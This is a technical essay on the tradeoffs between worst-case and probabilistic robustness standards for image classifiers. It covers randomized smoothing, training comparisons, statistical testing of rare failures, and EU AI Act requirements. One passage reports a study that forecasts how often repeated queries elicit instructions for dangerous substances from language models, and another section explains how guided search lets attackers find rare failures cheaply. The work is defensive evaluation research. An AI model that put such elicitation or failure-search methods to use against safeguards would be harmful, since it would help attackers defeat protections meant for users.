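Two other 2019 papers reached similar conclusions. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* reports that, on CIFAR-10 and similar datasets, unlabelled images provided over 95 percent of the improvement that the same number of labelled images would have given. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* proves that, with enough unlabelled data, robust learning in a Gaussian model can be almost as easy as ordinary learning.

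The CIFAR-10 network that led RobustBench in April 2026 used 300 million synthetic images and scored 11 points above Carmon and colleagues' 2019 result, even though RobustBench uses a stronger set of attacks. Architectures and training methods also changed over those seven years, so the extra data may account for only part of the improvement.

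## What is gained and lost when rare failures are allowed

For a linear classifier, allowing rare failures has the same effect as facing a weaker attacker. The accuracy gained and the protection lost both depend on how much weaker that attacker is, which is easy to calculate.

### The radius that remains

Suppose U(x) is a Euclidean ball of radius r, with perturbations drawn uniformly from it. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so if x is on the correct side and less than r from the boundary, the perturbations that cross it are misclassified and form a cap of the ball. The cap shrinks as x moves further from the boundary.

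Let v be the distance at which the cap takes up exactly a share ρ of the ball. The failing share of x then exceeds ρ whenever x is closer to the boundary than v. An attacker who can move x by at most v succeeds in the same cases, apart from ties. For any linear classifier and any data distribution, therefore,

probabilistic error at radius r and level ρ = worst-case error at radius v.

At ρ = 0, v equals r. At ρ = 1/2, v is 0, and only the label of x itself matters.

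In high dimensions, the coordinate of a random point in the ball along any given direction is nearly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of about r/√p. This gives v ≈ r·Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)/√p, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For p = 3,072 and ρ = 0.01, v is 2.33r/55.4, or about 4.2 percent of r. The table gives v as a percentage of r for a handwritten digit, a small colour image and a typical ImageNet photograph.

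| Input dimension p | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = one in a million | ρ = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 8.3% | 17% | 21% |
| 3,072 | 4.2% | 8.6% | 10.8% |
| 150,528 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

Making ρ smaller recovers little of the lost radius. For the small colour image, ρ would have to be about 10^−194 to keep half of r.

The loss is even greater when each colour value can change independently. For the earlier linear classifier with weights of +1 and −1, v is 2.4 percent of r at ρ = 0.01. If r is 8 colour steps out of 255, v is about 0.19 of a step. An image that barely meets the probabilistic standard could therefore fail if an attacker changed every colour value by one step.

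### What the smaller radius does to accuracy

Robey and colleagues apply this reasoning to two classes of normally distributed inputs. The class means lie at distance a on either side of the origin, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. An attacker who moves every input a distance r towards the boundary has the same effect as moving both means r closer to the origin. If r is less than a, the best linear classifier under the worst-case standard is therefore the ordinary best classifier for means at distance a − r. The same result holds under the probabilistic standard with v in place of r.

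Let π be the proportion of inputs with label +1. The best classifier projects each input onto the line through the two means and gives label +1 if the result is above

ln((1 − π)/π) / (2(a − v)).

If the classes are equally common, this threshold is 0 for every v, so the same classifier is best under all the standards. With a = 2, r = 1 and p = 3,072, it has a standard error of 2.3 percent, a probabilistic error of 2.5 percent at ρ = 0.01 and a worst-case error of 16 percent. The worst-case error is higher because it counts more failures, and using the worst-case standard doesn't make the classifier less accurate here.

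Accuracy suffers when one class is rarer. With π = 0.1 and the other values unchanged, the best classifiers for the three standards have these errors:

| Classifier chosen for | Standard error | Probabilistic error, ρ = 0.01 | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 1.2% | 1.3% | 8.7% |
| Probabilistic error | 1.2% | 1.3% | 8.6% |
| Worst-case error | 1.9% | 2.1% | 7.0% |

The worst-case classifier raises the threshold from 0.55 to 1.10. This protects more of the common class but increases the share of unaltered rare-class inputs that the classifier misses from 7 to 18 percent. The probabilistic classifier barely changes the threshold because its attacker can move an input by only 0.042. It is nearly as accurate as the ordinary classifier and nearly as vulnerable to attack.

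Robey and colleagues prove that, for any fixed positive ρ, the lowest probabilistic error exceeds the lowest standard error by at most a constant divided by √p, whereas the gap for worst-case error need not shrink. They describe the first result as the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy vanishing in high dimensions. The tradeoff vanishes because v shrinks to zero, and the worst-case protection that the probabilistic standard guarantees shrinks with it.

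The proof keeps r and a fixed as p grows. But if each colour value can change by a fixed amount, r grows in proportion to √p as image resolution increases. Then v stays constant, though it still shrinks as a share of r.

The same thing happens in linear regression, where the model predicts a number. Suppose there are 3,072 standard normal features, the true coefficients form a vector of length 1, the label noise has variance 1, and r = 1. With the true coefficients, the average squared error is 1 on unaltered inputs and about 1.07 at ρ = 0.01, but 3.6 in the worst case. A model that always predicts 0 has an average squared error of 2 under any perturbation. No linear model does better under the worst-case standard, so full protection doubles the error on unaltered inputs.

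These calculations assume flat boundaries. In 3,072 dimensions, the outermost 0.0003 percent of the radius contains 1 percent of the ball's volume. A classifier that failed only there would meet the standard at ρ = 0.01 and still resist almost any attack within r. At the other extreme, the classifier in Bungert and colleagues' example has a tiny pocket of errors around x and therefore no protected radius. Meeting the probabilistic standard doesn't determine a network's worst-case radius, which has to be measured.

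### Random and adversarial distances

We can also fix the distance to the boundary and ask how large a random perturbation must be to cause errors. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* measures this as the largest radius at which at most a share ρ of random perturbations change the label. For linear classifiers and ρ below 1/12, the paper proves that the average radius is between √p/√(2 ln(2/ρ)) and √p/√(1 − 12ρ) times the average distance to the boundary.

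For p = 3,072 and ρ = 0.01, these bounds are 17 and 59. The cap calculation gives a ratio of about 24, the inverse of 4.2 percent.

The paper also tests classifiers that distinguish handwritten 4s from 5s, with 784 pixels per image and every image scaled to length 1. For a linear classifier, the smallest change that flipped the label had an average length of 0.08, but random perturbations had to reach an average length of 0.97 before 1 percent of them flipped it. The ratio of these lengths, about 12, agrees with the cap formula. Classifiers with curved boundaries, based on polynomials of degree 2 and 3, had ratios of about 11 and 10, so the gap isn't limited to flat boundaries.

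The polynomial classifiers were also more accurate than the linear one, and an attacker had to make changes two to three times as large to fool them. Worst-case robustness and accuracy can both improve when a learner that was using too limited a class of classifiers switches to a broader one.

An example with four-pixel images shows how this can happen. Images in one class contain a vertical line, while those in the other contain a horizontal line and are slightly darker. A linear classifier can separate the classes only by brightness, so an attacker can fool the best one with a change of length 0.1. A quadratic classifier can detect the direction of the line, so the attacker needs a change of length 0.71 to fool it. Both classifiers label every unaltered image correctly.

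### Errors in noise and nearby errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, studied how far this relationship extends to neural networks. Suppose a network mislabels 1 percent of noisy copies of an image x, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the boundary were flat, the nearest error would be 2.33σ from x, whereas the noise typically has length about 55σ for a small colour image. Ford and colleagues found that the nearest errors around real images were at roughly the distance a flat boundary would imply.

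The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related guarantee for boundaries of any shape. Among all sets with a given probability under Gaussian noise, the region on one side of a flat boundary has the fewest noisy copies near it. If 1 percent of the noisy copies of x fail, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of a failure. Most of those copies have the right label, but an attacker can make any of them fail by moving it a short distance.

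The theorem doesn't guarantee that x itself is close to a failure, since all the failures could lie in a distant shell around x. The evidence about unaltered images comes from Ford and colleagues' measurements, so it might not apply to every network.

If the boundary is nearly flat, random failures have to become extremely rare before the distance to the nearest failure grows much. Increasing that distance from 2.33σ to 5σ would require reducing the error rate in noise from 1 percent to about one in 3.5 million.

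### A guarantee for a different classifier

Randomized smoothing, which classifies an input by a vote over noisy copies of it, can turn accuracy under noise into a worst-case guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the exact guarantee for Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

Let q be the probability that the original classifier correctly labels a noisy copy of x. An attacker who moves x by a distance r also moves all its noisy copies by r. For a given q, the attack does the most damage if the classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. In that case q falls to

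Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ).

If the original classifier labels a share q of the noisy copies correctly, the majority vote is right on every perturbation of length less than σ·Φ⁻¹(q). A perturbation of length σ can therefore succeed only if the original classifier already mislabels at least 16 percent of the noisy copies. The cruder argument for Ahmadi and colleagues' bound gave a threshold of 12 percent.

In practice, we must estimate q from a sample. Suppose σ = 0.25, with colour values from 0 to 1, and the classifier correctly labels all of 1,000 noisy copies. If q were below 0.993, the chance of it labelling them all correctly would be less than one in a thousand, so we can be 99.9 percent confident that q is at least 0.993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.993) is about 2.46, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62.

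For a small colour image, the noise typically has length 13.9, about 22 times the certified radius. The vote provides a guarantee, but only within the certified radius, a small part of the distance over which the original classifier was usually right.

The guarantee applies only to the vote. The original classifier may still fail on a perturbation much smaller than 0.62. Measuring that classifier's accuracy in noise and then deploying it without the vote gives no worst-case guarantee.

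A radius of 0.62 is also too small to cover the usual CIFAR-10 attack, which can change all 3,072 colour values by up to 8/255 and so move the image a distance of up to 1.74. Even if the classifier labelled every one of 100,000 noisy copies correctly, the certified radius at σ = 0.25 would be only 0.95. Certifying a radius of 1.74 from the same result would require a σ of about 0.46, almost half the full range of each colour value, and few classifiers are accurate with that much noise.

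Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent accuracy on ImageNet against perturbations of length up to 0.5. A larger σ can extend the certified radius, but it reduces accuracy.

### Training for most perturbations

Robey and colleagues compared their CVaR training with ordinary and adversarial training, using 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network labelled correctly, or that met the probabilistic standard.

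| Training | Unaltered | Randomly perturbed | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.01 | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 86.35 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Random perturbations | 94.21 | 91.15 | 86.35 | 79.19 | 1.08 |
| CVaR | 93.82 | 93.77 | 91.45 | 88.55 | 0.71 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38 | 84.15 | 83.18 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.83 | 84.69 | 83.77 | 82.90 | 50.02 |

At ρ = 0.01, the CVaR network scored 6.2 points higher than the PGD network on the probabilistic standard. This lead comes entirely from its accuracy on unaltered images, which was 9.4 points higher. From unaltered accuracy to the probabilistic standard, its score fell 5.3 points, compared with 2.1 for the PGD network. Adversarial training made the PGD network's labels more stable even under random perturbations, but more of those labels were already wrong on the unaltered images.

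At ρ = 0.01, Robey and colleagues' method leads DALE, another form of adversarial training, by 5.65 points in their table, although they claim a lead of more than six points over every competing method.

Under attack, the CVaR network did no better than the ordinary one. We would expect this from the linear calculation, but the agreement doesn't prove that the network's result has the same cause.

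The tradeoff for protection was much smaller on easier images. The next table compares CVaR with the adversarially trained network that scored highest at ρ = 0.01 on each dataset. That was DALE for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and PGD for MNIST.

| Images | CVaR's gain on unaltered images | Gain at ρ = 0.01 | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.0 points | 5.7 points | 49.3 points |
| SVHN | 1.2 points | 2.6 points | 48.9 points |
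| MNIST | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 68.4 points |

On MNIST, allowing rare failures gained almost nothing and gave up most of the protection. The case for allowing them is much stronger on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on unaltered images rose by nine points.

Robey and colleagues used 100 random perturbations to estimate each image's failing share. They state this number for MNIST and don't give a different one for the other datasets. At ρ = 0.01, an image passes if the model fails on at most one of the 100. An image with a true failing share of 2 percent, twice the permitted level, still passes about 40 percent of the time. An image with a true share of 0.5 percent, which should pass, fails 9 percent of the time.

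These errors partly cancel out over 10,000 test images, so the scores are more reliable than the result for any one image. But 100 draws are too few to test a much smaller tolerance. To be 95 percent confident that an image's failing share is below one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million draws with no failures. For the whole CIFAR-10 test set, that would take about 30 billion runs of the network.

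In Robey and colleagues' table, training on random perturbations made almost no difference to accuracy, even on randomly perturbed images, where it should help. Something was wrong with their version of this baseline, perhaps poor tuning, so the comparison may exaggerate the advantage of CVaR over training with simple noise.

### Whether adversarial training gives both

Adversarial training might make a separate method for probabilistic robustness unnecessary. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PRBench* with 229 networks, covering seven image datasets, ten architectures and 13 training methods. They sampled 100 perturbations of each test image and measured accuracy under several attacks.

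They conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for methods that target it. On CIFAR-10, the 18-layer network trained with PGD met the standard at ρ = 0.01 on 98.0 percent of images, compared with 89.8 percent for ordinary training.

These percentages leave out every image that the network mislabels before any perturbation. The PGD network mislabelled 16 percent of the unaltered images and the ordinary network mislabelled 5 percent, so leaving them out helps the PGD network far more. Multiplying each percentage by the network's accuracy on unaltered images gives the share of all test images that the network labels correctly and that meet the standard. This is the repaired standard that Bungert and colleagues proposed.

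| Training | Unaltered accuracy | ρ = 0.01, correctly labelled images only | ρ = 0.01, all images | AutoAttack accuracy | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 0.0% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 0.0% | 61 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 46.3% | 30 |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.6% | 98.1% | 85.9% | 44.8% | 27 |
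| AT-PR | 86.4% | 98.2% | 84.8% | 44.0% | 160 |

When we count all images, PGD training falls from near the top of this table to last place, and training on uniform noise comes first. PGD training leaves fewer images that are both classified correctly and robust to 99 percent of perturbations than ordinary training does.

Zhang and colleagues defend removing mislabelled images from the average by arguing that a stable wrong label isn't a form of robustness. That is true, but Robey and colleagues already count an image with a stable wrong label as a failure, because they give credit only when perturbed images get the correct label. Zhang and colleagues also quote another paper's statement that the robustness of a mislabelled image "should be 0", but a score of 0 would keep the image in the average.

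Their variant of adversarial training, KL-PGD, comes closer to supporting their claim. It finds the perturbation that most changes the network's probabilities across all classes, then trains the network to classify the perturbed image correctly. It slightly outperformed ordinary training at ρ = 0.01 on all images, and classified 45 percent of images correctly under attack. It was still 3.5 points behind training on uniform noise, and 6.6 points behind it on unaltered images.

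AT-PR, a hybrid method, runs several attacks on each training image and picks the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of failures. It performed similarly to KL-PGD but took about six times as long.

CVaR did much worse here than in Robey and colleagues' own experiments, where it met the standard on 88.6 percent of all images. It also took twice as long as PGD training, which matches the earlier count of network runs. It appeared to be 33 percent accurate under a 20-step PGD attack, but its accuracy fell to zero under AutoAttack.

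Adversarial training looks better when the test perturbations are larger than those used in training. The networks were trained with a perturbation limit of 8/255, or about 0.03. At a test limit of 0.12, the PGD network correctly labeled both an image and a random perturbation of it 79.5 percent of the time, compared with 66.4 percent for the network trained on uniform noise. Training on Gaussian noise instead closed the gap, reaching 79.6 percent. But when the test noise was also Gaussian, the PGD network scored 76.7 percent and the Gaussian-trained network 65.8 percent.

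Even if there is no attacker, an engineer who doesn't know the size or shape of future perturbations therefore has a reason to prefer adversarial training. That reason is weaker if recordings from deployment can supply the right kind of noise.

Zhang and colleagues also trained large transformers that had been pretrained on other images. The largest met the standard at ρ = 0.01 on 94.9 percent of all CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training, 96.0 percent after training on uniform noise and 86.5 percent after PGD training. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was still zero after ordinary or noise training, compared with 43 percent after PGD training. In these experiments, a larger network with more pretraining made failures rarer but gave no measurable protection against an attacker.

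Adversarial training also led to a larger difference between performance on training and test images. For the 18-layer PGD network, the average success rate under small random perturbations was 11 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with about 5 points lower after training on uniform noise. Zhang and colleagues relate this to an upper bound that has an extra term for adversarial training. The measurements are better evidence than the theory, because an upper bound can't show that the true difference has to be larger, and the extra term doesn't shrink as the number of training examples grows.

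### Where the ranking would change

Noise training beats PGD training at a tolerance of ρ = 0.01 but does much worse under attack, so the ranking must reverse at some smaller tolerance. Neither Robey and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested tolerances below 0.01.

The linear model suggests a rough way to estimate the crossing point. In that model, v grows in proportion to Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ), so we can extrapolate each network's score linearly in that quantity. Between ρ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, Robey and colleagues' CVaR network lost about 3.1 points for each unit of Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ), and their PGD network lost about 0.9. At those rates, the two scores would meet at a tolerance of about one in ten million. The same calculation for Zhang and colleagues' networks trained on uniform noise and with PGD gives a tolerance of a few in a billion.

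The true crossing points are probably at larger tolerances, because the scores of the CVaR and noise-trained networks fell faster as ρ decreased. Even at a tolerance of one in ten million, checking a single image would take about 30 million random draws.

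## When a deployed classifier may be allowed rare failures

No theorem can say whether a failing share of 1 percent, or of one in a million, is acceptable in a deployed classifier. That depends on facts about the system that an engineer can check:

- who or what chooses the perturbation
- how many tries there will be
- whether a perturbation that causes a failure once will do so again
- how much harm one failure does

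Sensor noise doesn't depend on what the classifier gets wrong. A user who retries may hit a failure by chance, and an attacker searches for one.

### Counting random tries

If a classifier fails on a share s of an input's perturbations, n independent random tries include at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. When s = 0.01, that probability is 63 percent for 100 tries and 99 percent for 459. When s is one in a million, reaching 99 percent takes about 4.6 million tries.

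Retrying helps both legitimate users and attackers. If a face-recognition system wrongly rejects 1 percent of a customer's photographs, the customer can take another, and two independent photographs both fail only once in 10,000 cases. If each of an impostor's attempts succeeds with probability s = 0.01, a limit of five attempts keeps the impostor's overall chance of success below 5 percent, but only if the impostor can't practise on another copy of the system.

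These figures apply to repeated tries on one input. Classifiers A and B from the first section have the same average-case error, 0.003. For A, 1,000 random perturbations of any input have a 95 percent chance of including at least one failure. For B, 997 of every 1,000 inputs never fail, however many perturbations someone tries. An engineer who expects retries therefore needs to know both the average failure rate and how failures are spread across inputs.

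When a service handles many different inputs once each, the average failure rate is enough to predict the number of failures. At a rate of one in a million, 100 million randomly perturbed inputs a day produce about 100 failures. Few people will mind if these are holiday photographs filed in the wrong album, but 100 missed tumours a day is far too many.

This arithmetic no longer holds if an attacker can reuse failures. Suppose a spammer sends a million messages through a filter with a failing share of 0.01. If every message has a new random perturbation, about 10,000 get through. If the spammer can resend a version that has worked, finding one takes about 100 tries, and nearly all the remaining messages get through. If the operator blocks each working version after 1,000 copies, about 91 percent of messages still get through. Blocking after 10 copies cuts this to 9 percent, so in this example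 the speed of the response matters more than the failing share.

### Why a guided search needs fewer tries

A guided search can find rare failures in far fewer tries than random sampling because it builds on near misses. Suppose one perturbation in a billion causes a failure, and a numerical score measures how close each perturbation comes to causing one. We can divide the search into nine stages, chosen so that one in ten of the perturbations that reach each stage also reaches the next. If the search tests 100 variations at each stage, based on the perturbations that got that far, it needs about 900 tries, whereas random sampling needs a billion on average.

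*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to test for rare events using a staged search. For an event with probability 1/n, random sampling needs on the order of n draws, while the staged search needs a number proportional to log n. The same arithmetic explains why a failure's rarity is weak protection against an attacker who searches for it. An attacker who can calculate the harmful direction, as with the earlier linear classifier, may need only one try.

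The shortcut doesn't work if failures are isolated points and nearby perturbations score no worse than any others, because the score then can't guide the search toward a failure. But hiding the score may not prevent a guided search, since attackers can use a substitute, as they did with the PDF classifiers.

### How many draws verify a failing share

A tester can check that the failing share is at most ρ by drawing random perturbations and counting the failures. If the true share were above ρ, the chance of seeing no failures in n draws would be less than (1 − ρ)^n. For ρ = 0.01 and n = 299, this is just under 5 percent, so seeing no failures supports the claim "at most 1 percent" at 95 percent confidence. For small ρ, the number of draws needed is roughly 3/ρ, which gives the earlier figure of 3 million draws for one in a million. A single failure doesn't rule out the claim, but it raises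 the number of draws needed at ρ = 0.01 from 299 to 473.

The calculation assumes the tester runs the test once on a finished classifier. Suppose a team builds 20 classifiers, each with a failing share of exactly 1 percent, and tests each on 299 fresh draws. The chance that at least one passes without a failure is about 64 percent. If the team deploys a classifier that passed and reports only its result, the stated confidence is wrong.

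Testing random perturbations of a single image supports a claim about that image alone. To estimate the average-case error, the tester can draw a new input each time and apply one random perturbation to it. If 3 million such draws produce no failures, the average-case error is probably below one in a million. By Markov's inequality, at most one input in 10,000 would then fail on more than 1 percent of its perturbations.

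The result holds only for the distribution that the tester used. If no set of perturbed inputs is more than k times as likely in deployment as in the test, the failure rate in deployment is at most k times the rate in the test. For example, if a classifier fails only in fog, and fog is ten times as common as the tester assumed, a failure rate of one in a million becomes one in 100,000. An engineer can often put a plausible limit on k for the weather, but k has no useful limit when an attacker can choose any perturbation.

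### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Testers can use a staged search too. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted multilevel splitting, a method from the 1950s for estimating the probabilities of rare events. They give each perturbation a margin, which is the network's highest score for a wrong label minus its score for the right one. The perturbation causes a failure if the margin reaches zero. With their main settings and uniform perturbations, the method works as follows:

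1. Draw 10,000 perturbations at random and keep the tenth with the highest margins.
2. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
3. Move each copy by a random walk of 1,000 small steps, refusing any step that leaves the perturbation set or takes the margin below the lowest one kept.
4. Keep the top tenth again, and repeat until the cut-off reaches zero.

The estimated failure probability is the product of the shares kept in each round and the share of failures in the last round. If seven rounds each keep a tenth of the perturbations and 30 percent of those in the next round are failures, the estimate is 0.1^7 × 0.3, or three in 100 million. If the running product falls below a preset minimum, the method stops and returns zero.

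Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that the network could violate exactly 172 of 500 properties. Splitting found violations of all 172, whereas 10 billion random draws missed eight. A typical run took about three seconds with splitting and three minutes with random sampling.

This network had only six inputs. On images, splitting agreed with random sampling where failures were common enough to sample, but the experiments had no independent check on its estimates for rarer ones. The random walks also have to explore the perturbation set thoroughly, because they can overlook failures elsewhere if they all stay near one group of near misses. Splitting therefore lacks the simple guarantee of 299 independent draws.

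Another of their experiments shows that a result for one perturbation size may not hold for a different one. They trained a network on handwritten digits to resist pixel changes of up to 0.1. After about 20 passes through the data, it started to become less robust to random changes of up to 0.3.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports that researchers have also used splitting to estimate how often autonomous-driving policies fail. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a method that takes less computation, which is to fit a normal distribution to the margins and calculate the share above zero. If the margins average five standard deviations below zero, the estimate is about three in 10 million. A few hundred draws are enough to produce this estimate, but they contain almost no information about whether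 the far tail is normal.

Webb and colleagues say that their method may be unsuitable when there is an effective adversary. An adversary might find failures whose total probability is below the preset minimum, or even zero. They justify tolerating failures on the grounds that few networks will ever be perfectly robust, and a manufacturer still has to decide whether a particular one is safe enough to deploy.

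### Weighting failures by use

Software engineers call the distribution of inputs that a system will meet in use its operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, use it to estimate the probability that a classifier mislabels the next input. They divide the possible inputs into cells small enough for every point in a cell to have the same correct label. If P_i is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and s_i is the share of that cell that the classifier mislabels, the total is

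P_1·s_1 + P_2·s_2 + … + P_k·s_k.

The table compares this estimate with ordinary test error and with an average that weights every cell equally. The first row is for an artificial problem with two-dimensional inputs.

| Data | Test error | Equal weights | Weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional points | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

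On MNIST, the choice of weights changes the estimate by a factor of three for the same network and cells. Most failures there are in cells to which the profile assigns low probability. In the two-dimensional problem, the failures are in a region where inputs are common, so using the profile raises the estimate.

The space of images has far too many cells to test them all. Zhao and colleagues compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers, divided up the compressed space and tested only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At 6.74 seconds per cell, the CIFAR-10 test would take about 43 hours on one machine. They calculated a confidence bound for the two-dimensional problem but not for the images.

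The estimate relies on six assumptions, some of which are doubtful. One is that the available data represent future use. Zhao and colleagues admit that this often fails because developers collect similar amounts of data for every class, however common each class is. They suggest estimating the profile from unlabelled recordings instead. Another assumption is that inputs are spread uniformly within each cell.

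The most troubling assumption is that the classifier's own majority label is correct in cells that contain no labelled data. If the classifier mislabels 90 percent of such a cell, the method records a failing share of 10 percent. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that detecting regions where the classifier does this badly would require a separate method.

Operational profiles can also guide the search for failures. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that testers who ignore the profile may waste their budget on adversarial examples that almost never occur in use, and proposes looking for the likely ones first. This makes sense if nobody is searching for the unlikely ones.

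Dong and colleagues connect these estimates to the safety of a whole system. They identify the hazards, use a fault tree to trace each one back to the component failures that could cause it, and derive a limit on how often each component may fail. Suppose a car runs a stop sign only if its classifier misreads the sign and the sign is missing from its map. If the classifier misreads one stop sign in 10,000, the map lacks one in 1,000, and the two failures are independent, the car runs one stop sign in 10 million. The true rate is higher if roadworks make both failures more likely.

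Their experiments also give some support to adversarial training when there is no attacker. On CIFAR-10, it raised ordinary test error from 8.5 to 16.3 percent but reduced the estimated rate of misclassification in use. The perturbations could change each colour value by up to 0.1, about three times the usual limit. This fits Zhang and colleagues' results for larger perturbations.

### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

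A test with a thousand inputs can't show directly what will happen with a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict this by extrapolation. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a query 99,999 times and then give a harmful answer. The researchers call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. It resembles the share of inputs on which a classifier fails, except that the randomness is in the output, not the input.

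Small probabilities add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, there is a 63 percent chance of at least one harmful answer. Often, though, most of the risk comes from a few queries with much higher probabilities, and a small test may not include any of them.

The forecast relies on a pattern that Jones and colleagues found in the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability exceeded by one query in n. Then −log Q(n) roughly follows a power law in n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by about the same factor. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives Q(100) = 10^−6 and Q(1,000) = 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so it should shrink by a third with each further tenfold increase, to −2.67 at 10,000 queries and −1.78 at 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore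 an elicitation probability of about 1.7 percent. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest results in the test.

They tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 86 percent of the time. But across all test sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the results was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the main method. Any estimate that infers rare failures from the shape of the common ones, including the normal fit to margins, could have similarly large errors.

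An error by a factor of 10 may be tolerable if the forecast is far below the acceptable limit, but not if it is only just below. An engineer could allow for such errors by requiring the forecast to be at most a hundredth of the limit, though even that wouldn't cover the largest errors.

The test and deployment queries came from the same distribution, and the deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to billions of queries but didn't check it at that scale. They also point out that real adversaries adapt their queries to the model, which the experiments didn't allow. A direct search for failures can find some that are too rare to matter in practice and miss others by covering the wrong queries. They suggest using both direct search and forecasting, and repeating the forecasts during deployment as new queries arrive.

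### What EU law and standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, treats accidental failures and deliberate attacks separately. It requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Under paragraph 4, they must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities, and lists adversarial examples as one such threat.

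Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that paragraph 4 matches what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, and that paragraph 5 covers adversarial robustness. The distinction therefore depends on whether the cause is intentional. They warn that the older EU Cybersecurity Act doesn't divide threats this way, although a certificate under that law can count towards compliance with Article 15.

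Neither paragraph sets a maximum failure rate. Providers must declare a system's accuracy and how they measured it, but Article 15 doesn't require them to declare a failure rate. The word "appropriate" suggests that some failures are acceptable. "As resilient as possible" is harder to interpret, since a provider can nearly always reduce failures further with more resources.

The requirements also apply to the whole system, not just the classifier. Paragraph 4 allows for backups and fail-safe plans, and paragraph 5 includes measures to detect and respond to attacks. A classifier that rarely fails could therefore be part of a compliant system if something else catches its failures.

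Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness and cybersecurity as separate subjects on which the Commission has requested standards. The draft on cybersecurity, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026 and had not yet become a harmonised standard, which providers can follow to be presumed compliant. According to the German standards body DIN (2026), the draft provides objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure adequately meets its goal.

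Outside the Act, safety engineers have general principles for deciding how much risk to accept. Dong and colleagues suggest requiring an AI system to be at least as safe overall as the human or conventional system it replaces. But they say that systems with machine-learning components lack the validated standards that guide conventional safety engineering.

### A road-sign classifier in bad weather

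An advocate of the probabilistic standard would allow this classifier rare failures. No adversary controls the fog and rain, and an engineer can estimate their distribution from recordings. A car also sees each sign many times as it approaches. If the classifier misreads 1 percent of frames independently, a majority vote over 11 frames is wrong only about four times in 10 billion. If the car still can't read a sign confidently, it can slow down or rely on its map.

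An advocate of the worst-case standard would question nearly every step. Errors in frames a fraction of a second apart aren't independent. If ice on the lens causes them, all 11 frames may be wrong together, and the failure rate stays at 1 percent. Failures can also repeat even without an attacker. If the classifier misreads a sign in low evening sun, every passing car with the same software may misread it on every clear evening. And if a million cars each pass 100 signs a day, a failure rate of one in a million per sign still means 100 misread signs a day.

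There is also a practical argument for a version of the worst-case standard here. A simulator might describe the weather with three numbers, such as fog density, rainfall and brightness. With 100 levels of each, there are a million combinations, so a tester could check every one for a given sign. No one could do this for all possible changes to 3,072 colour values. The weather test could still miss failures between the levels, or in weather the simulator portrays badly.

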